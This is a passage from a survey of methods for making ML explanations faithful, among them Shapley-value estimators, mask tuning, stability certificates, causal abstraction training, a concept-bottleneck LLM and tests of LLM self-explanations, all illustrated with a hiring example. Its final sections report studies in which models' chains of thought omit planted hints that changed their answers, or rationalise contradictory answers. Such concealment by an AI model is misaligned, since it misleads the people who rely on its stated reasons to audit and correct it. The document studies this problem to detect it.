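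The bracketed term is the amount feature $i$ adds to a set of features that lacks it. The formula averages this amount over all such sets, giving each set size equal total weight. In the earlier hiring example, "Woman" adds 0.4 to the rejection score if "sorority" is absent and nothing if "sorority" is present. The sets without "sorority" have half the total weight, so the Shapley value of "Woman" is 0.2.

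With three features, there are only four sets to consider for each one. An image divided into 196 patches has $2^{195}$. A popular approximation, KernelSHAP, samples some of the sets and finds the numbers that best fit the resulting scores, but it has to start again for every input. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a network to output the numbers directly:

1. Train a surrogate, a second model that reproduces the original model's outputs on complete inputs as closely as it can when some features are masked. The surrogate supplies $v(S)$.
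2. Take a training input and have the explainer network output one number per feature. For tables of data, add the same amount to each number so that they sum to $v(\text{all})-v(\varnothing)$, the total that Shapley values must reach.
3. Draw a random set $S$ and calculate the squared error $\left(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\right)^2$.
4. Adjust the explainer to reduce the error, and repeat with new inputs and sets.

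Training doesn't require calculating any true Shapley values. The explainer with the lowest possible average error outputs exact Shapley values if the totals are correct and the sets come from the right distribution, which favours very small and very large sets. A real network only approximates this ideal explainer.

On datasets of census records, company bankruptcies and news articles, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model runs per explanation to match the accuracy of one FastSHAP run. The fastest sampling method needed between 200 and 500. The reference values for measuring accuracy came from running KernelSHAP until its estimates settled.

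For images, that would have taken too much computation, so Jethani and colleagues measured how well a third network could recognise images with the top-ranked regions removed or with only those regions visible. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, FastSHAP did better than KernelSHAP with the same surrogate when the top-ranked regions were removed (0.51 against 0.61, lower is better). It did slightly worse when only those regions were visible (0.79 against 0.82, higher is better).

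The main gain is speed. FastSHAP explained 1,000 Imagenette photographs in about 2.4 seconds, while KernelSHAP took nearly ten hours. Training took about two and a half hours, but half of that was spent on the surrogate model, which KernelSHAP also needed. At those rates, FastSHAP saves time when there are more than about 125 photographs to explain. On CIFAR-10, another image collection, training took longer, and the threshold is about 720 images.

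*FastSHAP*'s image experiments used ResNet-50. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) uses vision transformers instead and treats each of the 196 patches in an image as a feature. Madsen and colleagues cite both as following the principle of separate training.

FastSHAP doesn't alter the deployed model, which is convenient for the company but means that the explainer learns from a model that imitates the deployed one. A hiring model fine-tuned on masked inputs could supply $v(S)$ itself, which would eliminate the imitation error. Even exact Shapley values would not replace directly testing how a change to the résumé affects the model's output.

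### Tuning the model around its own masks

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) argue in *Discriminative Feature Attributions* that importance measures are inaccurate because erasing irrelevant parts of the input, such as the sky behind a camel, changes a model's output. Their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), searches for the smallest part of each image that preserves the model's output and tunes the model to ignore the removal of the rest.

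Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for the others, and let $x_m$ be the image with the other pixels replaced by a uniform colour near the dataset's average. DiET alternates between two objectives:

$$\text{mask:}\quad \min_m\;\|m\|_1+\lambda_1\|f(x)-f(x_m)\|_1$$

$$\text{model:}\quad \min_f\;\|f(x)-f(x_m)\|_1+\lambda_2\|f_b(x)-f(x)\|_1$$

Here $f_b$ is the original model and $f$ is the copy being tuned. The mask objective rewards keeping few pixels without changing the output. The model objective rewards giving the same output with and without the other pixels, while staying close to the original model on complete images. The procedure is as follows:

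1. Start with an exact copy of the original model and masks that keep every pixel.
2. Hold the model fixed and improve the mask for each training image.
3. Round the masks to zeros and ones, keeping fewer pixels in each round.
4. Hold the masks fixed and tune the model, then return to step 2.

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on three image datasets. In Hard MNIST, the digit to recognise sits somewhere on a coloured background among smaller digits and noise. The second dataset was for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, and they added a barely visible patch of noise to every normal X-ray. The original model relied only on this patch, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when they moved the patch to the pneumonia images. The third was a hair-colour task built from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, in which they made dark hair correlate with glasses.

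| | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the original model, complete images | 99.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Agreement with the original model, masked images | 98.7% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Overlap between DiET's explanation and the known important pixels | 0.461 | 0.821 | not known |
| Best overlap among four gradient-based methods | 0.389 | 0.528 | not known |

The first two rows give agreement with the original model's predictions, not task accuracy. Overlap is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either, so 1 is a perfect match. The X-ray result is the most convincing because the flipped patches had shown what the original model used. On Hard MNIST, the important pixels are those of the digit, and a model might need only some of them. An inherently interpretable network scored 0.465 there, about the same as DiET.

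DiET also worked on models trained to produce misleading gradients. On the manipulated X-ray model, its overlap was 0.631, compared with 0.004 for the best gradient-based method.

Training on random masks prepares a model for any set of missing features, while DiET prepares it only for the features its own explanations leave out. Bhalla and colleagues argue that DiET therefore loses less accuracy. To compare the two methods, they masked pixels known to be unimportant and measured how much the output changed. On Hard MNIST, it changed by 0.027 for DiET, 0.107 for the original model and 0.167 for a model trained on random masks.

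This result is surprisingly bad for random masking, but the two models differed in their training targets as well as their masking. DiET learned to match the original model's outputs, while the randomly masked model learned from the labels. The models were also convolutional networks, so the result may not apply to other architectures. Random masking doesn't always reduce accuracy, since Madsen and colleagues found no overall loss on text.

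A drawback of DiET's search for the smallest sufficient mask is that it can omit redundant features. In the hiring example, keeping "Woman" and the employment gap preserves the full rejection score, and so does keeping "sorority" and the gap. The search can therefore return a mask that drops "Woman", because that mask is as small and sufficient as one that includes it. Bhalla and colleagues prove that the ideal version of their method finds the correct mask, but their proof applies only when there is no redundancy of this kind.

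The objective also does not clearly prevent a mask's shape from encoding the answer. The tuned model receives only masks fitted to it, so in principle it could learn to use the shape of a mask as well as the pixels inside. The overlap with known pixels suggests that this did not happen much in the tests. To check a particular model, an auditor could apply the mask from an "enlarged heart" X-ray to a normal one. If the answer becomes "enlarged heart" for many such pairs, the model is probably basing its diagnosis on the mask's shape.

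### Guaranteeing that an explanation is stable

An explanation that seems sufficient may stop being so when the model receives slightly more of the input. In one photograph of a goldfish, SHAP selected a quarter of the image that was enough for a vision transformer to predict "goldfish". Adding a single patch changed the prediction to "axolotl". Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, call an explanation stable if adding features to it never changes the prediction. Testing every combination is infeasible, so they alter the model to make a limited guarantee possible.

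Their method masks the input many times at random, leaving each feature visible with probability $\lambda$, and averages the model's outputs. A feature can affect only the copies in which it is visible, so adding one feature moves the average for any class by at most $\lambda$. If the leading class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, each added feature can narrow the gap by at most $2\lambda$. The prediction therefore cannot switch while the number of added features is below

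$$r=\frac{p_A-p_B}{2\lambda}$$

| Share of features left visible ($\lambda$) | Most added features that any guarantee can cover | Added features covered if the gap is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 3 |

The company would have to hide seven-eighths of the résumé in every copy to guarantee even three extra words. The same formula, applied to the probabilities for the complete input, limits how many features outside the explanation an auditor can remove from that input without changing the prediction.

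The guarantee holds only for the averaged model, so the company would have to use that model for its decisions. Xue and colleagues choose the masks so that 64 runs give the exact average. Accuracy fell as they hid more of the input, most sharply for ResNet-50 and less for a vision transformer and RoBERTa. They describe the loss as small, but two years later, in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) called the trade-off severe. The guarantees are also very conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that changed the prediction, explanations often survived additions covering up to half the image.

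Jin and colleagues replace the absolute guarantee with a stability rate, the probability that adding up to $r$ randomly chosen features leaves the prediction unchanged. An auditor estimates it by sampling additions and counting how often the prediction survives. This works for any number of added features and needs no averaging, so the company can keep its model and its accuracy. The number of samples required is

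$$N\geq\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

for an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability $1-\delta$. For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 samples. If the auditor only wants to establish that no more than 5% of additions change the prediction, 59 samples are enough, provided that none of them does.

Jin and colleagues present this smaller test as a way to certify absolute stability as well, but it allows exceptions that could matter a great deal to an applicant. Suppose an explanation lists 50 words of a 200-word résumé, and an auditor samples additions of up to three words from the other 150. If "Woman" is among those 150 and always changes the decision, it appears in only about 2% of the possible additions. There is about a 31% chance that none of the 59 samples includes it. An auditor who added each of the 150 words by itself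 would be certain to find it.

Mild averaging can still help. Jin and colleagues found that leaving at least half of the features visible usually made predictions more stable with little loss of accuracy. They also proved that, in a simplified setting, averaging multiplies the worst-case instability by $\lambda$. For example, if the original model's guaranteed stability rate was 80%, leaving half the features visible would raise it to 90%.

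Neither kind of certificate shows that the listed words caused the decision. For example, a model that rejects everyone is stable under any explanation. The auditor also has to check that the model handles masked inputs sensibly.

### Comparison with masked fine-tuning

The methods leave the company with different amounts of work, both before deployment and for each decision:

| Method | What the company prepares | Explanations it supports | Work for each new input |
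|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | A selector and a predictor | Its own selections | One run of the selector |
| FastSHAP | A surrogate and an explainer | Shapley values | One run of the explainer |
| DiET | A tuned copy of the model, using its training data | Small masks that preserve the output | A new search for the mask |
| Multiplicative smoothing | A model accurate enough under heavy masking | Any selection of features | 64 model runs per prediction |
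| Masked fine-tuning | The model itself, trained on random masks | Any importance measure | From one run to a long search, depending on the measure |

A trained explainer can fail on unfamiliar inputs even when the model doesn't. If applicants start sending résumés in a new format, the hiring model might still score them accurately while the explainer produces meaningless explanations. With FastSHAP, an auditor can check a disputed case by estimating the Shapley values with a slower method, which took about 35 seconds per photograph on Imagenette. REAL-X has no equivalent calculation to compare against, so the auditor has to test its selections by masking. DiET and masked fine-tuning don't need an explainer network, but the auditor still has to check that the model itself gives sensible outputs for masked résumés in the new format.

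DiET is also less suitable than masked fine-tuning for comparing rival explanations. Its model is trained on inputs with gaps left by DiET's own masks, so a competing explanation that removes other features may do badly only because the model wasn't trained on those gaps. Bhalla and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing DiET's explanations on the original model, where they still generally beat gradient-based ones, but that model hadn't been trained on inputs with gaps at all. Training with random masks would favour neither list if the applicant's lawyer tested her own list of words against the company's.

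## Adding a layer of named concepts to an opaque model

Even if the lawyer's list of words beats the company's, it may not show whether the hiring model penalises women. A résumé can reveal gender through "sorority", a netball team, maternity leave or a first name. A single line can also contain several ideas. Masking "Member of Woman's Chess Club" hides both the applicant's gender and a hobby, so if the score changes, the test can't show which one the model reacted to.

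A claim about a concept, an idea that people recognise, would be closer to what she needs. One testable claim of this kind is that particular numbers inside the network represent the model's estimate of the applicant's gender. An auditor could replace those numbers with the ones the model computes for a man's résumé and leave the rest unchanged. If the claim is true, the score should change as it would if someone had rewritten the whole résumé as a man's.

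Ordinary training does not reward a network for storing gender in one place. Some researchers therefore train an existing architecture to respond correctly to such swaps, while others add a small layer of named concepts just before the output.

### Training a network to pass a swapping test

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training. The designer writes down a simple procedure that the network should follow, and assigns each variable in it to a group of the network's internal numbers. Each training step then works like this:

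1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the numbers assigned to a variable.
2. Run it on another input, the base, but overwrite those numbers with the recorded ones.
3. Make the same swap in the written procedure and treat its output as the correct answer.
4. Adjust the network so that its output moves closer to that answer.

In symbols, training minimises

$$\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\left(\mathcal{C}_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b),\;\mathcal{N}_{H\leftarrow H(s)}(b)\right)$$

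where $\mathcal{C}$ is the procedure, $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, $b$ and $s$ are the base and source, $V$ is the variable and $H$ is the group of numbers assigned to it. If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the network provably follows the procedure at the level of detail the designer wrote down.

An example from Geiger and colleagues shows why correct answers aren't enough. Suppose a network should invite an applicant only if she has both a degree ($d$) and a licence ($l$), each recorded as 1 or 0. It computes $h_1=0.45d+0.05l$ and $h_2=0.05d+0.5l$, and invites her if their sum exceeds 1. The sum is 1.05 if she has both qualifications and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right.

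The designer intended $h_1$ to mean "has a degree" and $h_2$ to mean "has a licence". Suppose an applicant has only a licence, with an $h_2$ of 0.5, and we replace their $h_1$ with 0.45, the value from someone with only a degree. The procedure now has both qualifications and issues an invitation, but the network doesn't because its total is 0.95. Each number also contains a little information about the other qualification. This network passed 81.25% of the possible swaps, and one training step raised that to 100% without changing its ordinary answers.

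The main image experiment used grids of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training images never had certain digits in certain positions, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right.

| Training method | Correct answers, training images | Correct answers, test images | Swaps passed, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 20.6% |
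| Ordinary, plus new images made by swapping digits | 99.4% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 99.6% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, without swaps between positions | 99.4% | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The last row suggests that most of the gain came from moving a digit's internal numbers from one position to another, which trained the network on the missing combinations. Making new images by swapping digits did nearly as well for the same reason.

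The two methods differed more clearly on a language task. BERT, a pretrained language model, had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With extra training sentences, its answers were nearly perfect, but its pass rate on swaps was very low. Interchange intervention training brought both its accuracy and its pass rate close to 100%. An auditor who saw only the answers could not have told which network had the intended structure.

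The method doesn't always work. In a task where an agent follows written commands on a grid, the best version got 26% of cases right when the required action sequence had an unfamiliar length, and it passed only 8% of swaps.

Results also depend on which internal numbers the designer chooses to represent the variable. BERT did worse when those numbers were in its first few layers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to patients with type 1 diabetes, also warns that different choices can give different results.

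### Learning from edited texts

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) trains a second model to imitate how the black box responds when somebody edits a text to change one concept. This method doesn't require a correct procedure for the task, which nobody can write down for a task like judging a résumé.

Their test data came from *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark that Abraham and colleagues built from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers expanded the set to 15,089 texts by rewriting what the reviews said about food, service, noise or ambiance while trying to keep everything else the same. If a model gives a review four stars but the version with bad service only two, the difference measures the effect of service on that model's rating. Researchers can then test how well an explanation method predicts this effect without access to the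 edited review. Abraham and colleagues called the results for the methods available at the time "starkly negative".

A causal proxy model starts as a copy of the black box and learns to give the same output on ordinary reviews. It also has a set of internal numbers reserved for each concept, and learns to minimise

$$\text{CE}\left(\mathcal{N}(\tilde{x}),\;\mathcal{P}_{H\leftarrow H(s)}(x)\right)$$

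Here $x$ is the original review and $\tilde{x}$ is the edited one, in which the service is bad. $\mathcal{N}$ is the black box, $\mathcal{P}$ is the proxy, $H$ is the set of numbers reserved for service, $s$ is any other review with a complaint about service, and CE (cross-entropy) measures how far apart the two outputs are. In this step the proxy's only text input is the original review, so only the swapped numbers can indicate that the service has become bad. The proxy therefore has to store its information about service in those numbers. A simpler version of the proxy skips the swap and instead adds to the review a special token that names the change.

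With BERT as the black box, both versions predicted the effect of an edit with an error of 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. Because human editing is expensive, Wu and colleagues also tried pairing each review with an existing one that differed in the relevant concept. The simpler version's error was then 0.63, still below the earlier method's 0.74.

A more direct method did about as well. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite each review, then ran the black box on the result. With GPT-2 as the black box, the error was 0.43, compared with 0.41 for the proxy with reserved numbers. With an older recurrent network, rewriting did better, at 0.49 compared with 0.54. They objected to the cost and delay of calling GPT-3, but language models have improved so much since 2022 that direct rewriting is now a stronger alternative. It also tests the deployed model itself.

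A company can get the same advantage by deploying a proxy in place of the original model. The proxies' task accuracy (macro-F1) was within 0.03 of that of the models they copied. The BERT proxy with reserved numbers predicted its own responses better than the original's, with an error of 0.38.

The reserved numbers separated the concepts imperfectly. When Wu and colleagues traced which words in one review acted through the numbers for service, they found the expected "friendly" and "waiter", but also "delicious", a word about food.

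### Writing the output as a sum of concepts

Steerling-8B, the language model from Guide Labs, has the concepts built into its architecture. Most of it is an ordinary opaque network, which engineers call the backbone. The backbone turns the text into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and a final linear layer converts that into a score for every word the model could output next. Guide Labs inserted a small layer between the two that rewrites the hidden state as a sum:

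$$\ell_y=\sum_c a_c\,(v_c\cdot w_y)+\varepsilon\cdot w_y$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the score for output word $y$, and $w_y$ is the final layer's vector for that word. Each concept $c$ has a learned vector $v_c$ and an activation $a_c$ between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the model detects the concept. The residual $\varepsilon$ is the part of the hidden state that the concepts do not reproduce.

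Suppose such a model has to answer "accept" or "reject" for a résumé, and only three concepts are active:

| Concept | Activation | Effect on "reject" at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gaps | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Women's organisations | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Software engineering | 0.7 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| Residual | | | 0.6 |
| Total score for "reject" | | | 1.3 |

If "reject" scores 1.3 and "accept" scores 1.0, the model rejects the applicant. Removing "women's organisations" lowers the "reject" score by exactly 0.9, to 0.4, because the layer only adds its terms together and the other terms stay the same. The explanation therefore meets the agreement condition with no error. The concept may also affect "accept". If it was lowering that score by 0.2, removing it raises "accept" to 1.2, and the model now accepts her.

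The prediction is exact only if the residual stays fixed. The residual is the hidden state minus the concepts, so software that recalculated it after the removal would raise it from 0.6 to 1.5, and the score would return to 1.3. Anyone could also attach 33,000 random vectors to any language model, put the rest of the hidden state in a residual, and get an equally exact sum. Exactness is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is useful. A useful explanation also needs concepts that account for most of the prediction and have accurate names.

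### How Guide Labs trained the model

To get the names, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages of text, grouped similar tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the rest of the training text. The labels include 38 for references to demographic groups, which would matter to the applicant's lawyer.

Steerling-8B learned to predict these labels for each passage. It also has about 100,000 unlabelled concepts, which learn to reproduce what the labelled ones miss. Guide Labs works out what these mean afterwards from the words each one makes more likely, according to its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*. Their names are therefore post-hoc explanations, even though their contributions are exact. Training also drops the residual at random so that the model relies on it less, and penalises overlap between labelled and unlabelled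 concepts.

The backbone is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. This extends the idea behind masked fine-tuning to pretraining, so the text generator learns to handle a mask token. Guide Labs initially increased the typical share of masked words from 20% to 80% during training. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, began to fall around the midpoint, apparently because so little text remained visible. In a short follow-up run, drawing masking rates from a uniform distribution raised the MMLU score from 0.298 to 0.416, while rates centred on 80% lowered it to 0.280. The company used uniform rates for a further 150 billion tokens of training.

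Madsen and colleagues score the importance of input words using integrated gradients along a path from the mask token to the real word. The model was trained on the two ends of this path but not on the blends in between, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as made up of states from training. An auditor would therefore do better to mask the word and run the model again.

Guide Labs says the concept layer makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. It pretrained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens and reports average benchmark scores within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times more computation. Those models also differ in their data and design, so the comparison doesn't show how much the concept layer itself reduces performance. To measure that, Guide Labs compared smaller models with and without the layer, and found a small reduction that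 did not grow with scale.

### How much the concepts explain

Coverage is the share of a prediction that comes from concepts instead of the residual. Guide Labs measures it as

$$\frac{|K|+|U|}{|K|+|U|+|R|}$$

where $K$, $U$ and $R$ are the total contributions of the labelled concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the residual to the score of one output word. The average for Steerling-8B is 0.876, and Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, a post about the base model, gives a figure of over 84%.

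Unlabelled concepts count fully towards coverage. A word could reach 90% with 10% from labelled concepts and 80% from unlabelled ones, and an applicant would learn very little from that explanation. An average can also hide poor coverage of a particular decision. In the résumé example, the three concepts add up to 0.7 and the residual is 0.6, so coverage is only 54%. If the residual has no effect on "accept", the applicant would have been accepted without it, so an unnamed factor decided the outcome.

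Removing the residual would make coverage 100% by construction. Guide Labs tried this on a smaller model but kept the residual because the model lost too much capability without it. This seems inconsistent with the documentation for Guide Labs' public code package, which describes the residual as a "small correction term".

The evidence about the names is mixed. A language model compared each sampled concept's name with the words the concept makes most likely, and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5. Nine human annotators who saw only the words typical of passages with a given label found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and none in 17%, with the rest borderline. When annotators rated names without knowing who had written them, automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and human-written names averaged 3.50. This is good evidence that the names suit the labelled text,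 but it doesn't test what the variables inside Steerling-8B respond to.

Guide Labs also reports an error of 0.002 for detecting labelled concepts. This is an average over more than 33,000 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage, so the error can be small even if detection is poor. If a passage has about eight labels, as in the company's test of its labelling model, giving every concept the same low probability would give an error of about 0.0023.

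### Where the design falls short

Steerling-8B is partly interpretable. An auditor can inspect its last step, but the backbone that sets each activation is still a black box. A strict concept bottleneck would predict from named concepts alone, but Gao and colleagues report that such models often lose accuracy because those concepts leave out useful information. Madsen and colleagues call Steerling-8B "inherently interpretable" only for specified questions, and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

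One weakness is concept leakage, where a concept carries information that its name omits. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. Its activation might be 0.9 for women's teams and 0.6 for men's. Removing "sports" would still have exactly the predicted effect, but an auditor reading the name would miss the discrimination. To discourage leakage, Guide Labs replaced the model's activations with the true labels for much of training, since a label that is only "present" or "absent" cannot carry extra information. It used the labels at least half the time during pretraining, because in small trials, using them less often made the concepts match their names less well. In the later stage of 150 billion tokens, it used the labels less so that the model would rely more on its own activations.

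Information about gender can also be in two places. Late in pretraining, the labelled and unlabelled concepts began to overlap, so removing a labelled concept might leave an unlabelled copy still in use. Gao and colleagues describe another language model, CB-LLM, whose training removes information about the named concepts from the unnamed part.

The backbone can also discriminate before the concept layer. Suppose the word "Woman" makes it treat a short career break as more serious, which raises the activation of "employment gaps" from 0.5 to 0.8. That adds 0.45 to the rejection score, all of it attributed to "employment gaps". Removing the concept "women's organisations" would not change that increase.

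The exact prediction also doesn't extend to changes made inside the backbone. Guide Labs steers what the model writes by adding a concept's vector at earlier layers. In a version from late in pretraining, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the company applied their vectors. The company thought this was because the model had never been trained with such changes, so it added them to the next stage of training.

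In a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B*, a commenter objected that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable while the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The additive layer resolves part of this objection, because removing a concept with a large contribution changes the output. However, the concept could still represent something different from its label.

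No independent test of Guide Labs' figures appears to have been published. Outsiders can use the public code to compute the sum themselves. They could also adapt a test from *CEBaB* by editing résumés so that only the applicant's gender changes, then measuring how much of the change in the score comes from concepts whose names mention gender.

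## Testing explanations that a language model writes about itself

Only someone who can run Steerling-8B's software can test the concepts inside it. If the hiring company screens résumés with an ordinary chatbot, anyone with access to it can ask why it rejected the applicant and get an answer in plain English, perhaps that she lacked relevant experience. Self-explanations like this are now the kind most users see, because chatbots are widely available and, as Madsen, Chandar and Reddy point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), often give reasons unprompted.

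To test an explanation such as "She lacked relevant experience", an auditor first has to turn it into a claim about what the model would do with a different résumé, because the explanation doesn't specify which words to mask.

### Why the reasons sound convincing

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the idea of programs that explain themselves back to MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s that could explain a decision because it worked by applying written rules. A neural network has no such rules, so researchers trained networks on explanations that people had written and asked other people to rate the networks' explanations.

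Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, studied one of these systems, e-UG, which answers questions about images and gives a reason. One component picks the answer. A second component receives the question, the answer and information from inside the first component, then writes the reason. The second component could therefore write a sensible reason from the question and answer alone, as a person could without knowing how the system works.

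Ambsdorf removed these extra inputs one by one and compared how closely the parts of the input that mattered to the answer matched the parts that mattered to the reason. On one of two datasets, the match improved for the text but not for the images. On the other, it improved for neither. His comparison relies on integrated gradients, which can be unreliable, so the improvement is only modest evidence.

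Training a chatbot on human approval rewards whatever convinces people, even though the chatbot has no separate component that writes explanations. If the hiring model penalised "Woman", raters would probably prefer a false explanation that cited inexperience to the true one.

### Editing what the model says mattered

Madsen and colleagues designed tests that require only the ability to send prompts. One asks the model for a counterfactual, an edited input that would get the opposite answer. They illustrate it with a résumé and Llama 2, an open chatbot with 70 billion parameters:

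1. Ask whether the candidate suits a senior software engineering job. Llama 2 answered no.
2. Ask the model to edit the résumé, changing five words or fewer, so that it would answer yes. It changed a biology degree to a computer science degree.
3. Open a new session and ask the original question about the edited résumé. Llama 2 answered yes, so the explanation passed.

The new session is necessary because the chatbot might otherwise answer yes only because the conversation had asked for a yes.

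A pass shows that the edit was enough to change the answer, but the model may still have left something out. A computer science degree might outweigh a penalty for "Woman" that is still there, so the lawyer should also remove "Woman" and ask again, whatever reason the model gives. A model also doesn't need self-knowledge to pass. Madsen and colleagues note that it could pass by imitating people well, both when it judges a résumé and when it edits one.

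Large edits tell us even less about why a model classified a text as it did. Madsen and colleagues asked Llama 2 to make a scathing film review positive with as few changes as possible, and it rewrote the whole review as praise. This counted as faithful because the model then classified the new review as positive, but a complete rewrite can't show which of the original complaints had mattered.

An explanation that fails the test is wrong, but the model might still give a correct one when prompted differently, although rewording the prompts made little difference for Llama 2. In tests of five open models on four tasks, Llama 2 and Mistral produced consistently faithful edits only for film reviews, and Falcon did badly on all four tasks.

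Those models are now several generations old. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models' edits change their own answers more often, with a correlation of 0.87, and that the edits stay close in meaning to the original text. The larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words people gave as reasons. This overlap makes the edits more plausible as explanations, but the evidence that they are faithful comes from the changed answers.

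### Hiding the words the model names

The same researchers adapted the erasure test to self-explanations:

1. Ask the model to classify a film review. Tell it that the text may contain redacted words and that it may answer "unknown".
2. In a new session, ask it to list the words without which nobody could determine the review's sentiment. It might list "great" and "amazing".
3. Replace those words with a redaction marker, and repeat the first prompt in another new session. The explanation passes if the answer is now "unknown".

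In a variant, the model redacts the words itself. Both versions are stricter than a test that measures a drop in the score, because the model has to stop giving its original answer. They also work for chatbots that don't reveal a score.

An explanation passes if the model can't classify the text once the listed words are redacted. But a model that answered "unknown" whenever it saw a redaction marker would pass with any list, so an auditor should also redact the same number of random words. A list with far more words than necessary would also pass. The model could even redact the entire review, though Madsen and colleagues didn't see this happen. If the explanation fails, the remaining text had enough information for the model to answer, so the list was incomplete or wrong.

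Llama 2's lists passed consistently on only two tasks: simple question answering and judging whether one text follows from another. For film reviews, the much smaller Mistral model was far better at listing the important words, while Falcon did best when it redacted the words itself. Because the results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation, Madsen and colleagues concluded that users cannot generally trust self-explanations.

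The test assumes that the model interprets a redaction marker correctly. Mentioning redaction in the prompt barely affected Llama 2's accuracy on complete texts, which is reassuring but doesn't show how the model handles redacted texts. Madsen and colleagues also argue that the marker causes no problems because Llama 2 did about equally well whether a program or the model inserted it. This is weaker evidence than a check like MaSF would provide, because the same marker is in the text either way.

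### Adding a hint and reading the reasoning

Many newer models write a chain of thought before they answer, but it may omit something that changed the answer. To test for this, Chen, Benton and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions in 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
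2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. One hint says that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In Young's own experiment, the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and averaged 69.7% over 10,276 switched answers. The rates depended little on model size.

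DeepSeek-R1 was in both experiments, and its rate in Young's was 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. Even within his own experiment, the rates depended on how he classified the reasoning:

| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, according to a single AI judge | Acknowledged, according to a phrase search and AI panel |
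|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The single judge decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method first searched for phrases such as "professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement, so it would count reasoning that mentioned the professor's opinion only to dismiss it. This probably explains much of the gap in the second row.

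A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that the models were told to select one answer, which doesn't require listing what influenced them. Either way, a rejected applicant who sees only the final answer could miss a reason that appears in the chain of thought, so her lawyer should ask for both.

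If the hint doesn't appear in the reasoning, the reasoning probably omits something that changed the answer. This isn't certain because Young ran each question only once without a hint, and almost any added sentence might change a low-confidence answer. Running each question several times with and without the hint would reduce this problem.

A model whose reasoning mentions the hint may still leave out other influences. According to Young's summary of work by Cornish and Rogers, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A hiring chatbot could likewise mention a planted note from a manager but omit the influence of gender.

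Models can also give unfaithful explanations without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases in which a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and justifies each answer differently. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether the first of two candidates has more experience, and yes again when asked whether the second does. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

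### Testing whether an explanation predicts other answers

A hint test yields evidence only when the hint changes the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests of this kind will find less and less as models become harder to mislead. They instead measure how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's other decisions:

1. Give the model a case, such as a patient's details, and record its diagnosis and explanation.
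2. Choose a similar case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. Have a reader predict the model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. Run the model on the second case and check both predictions.

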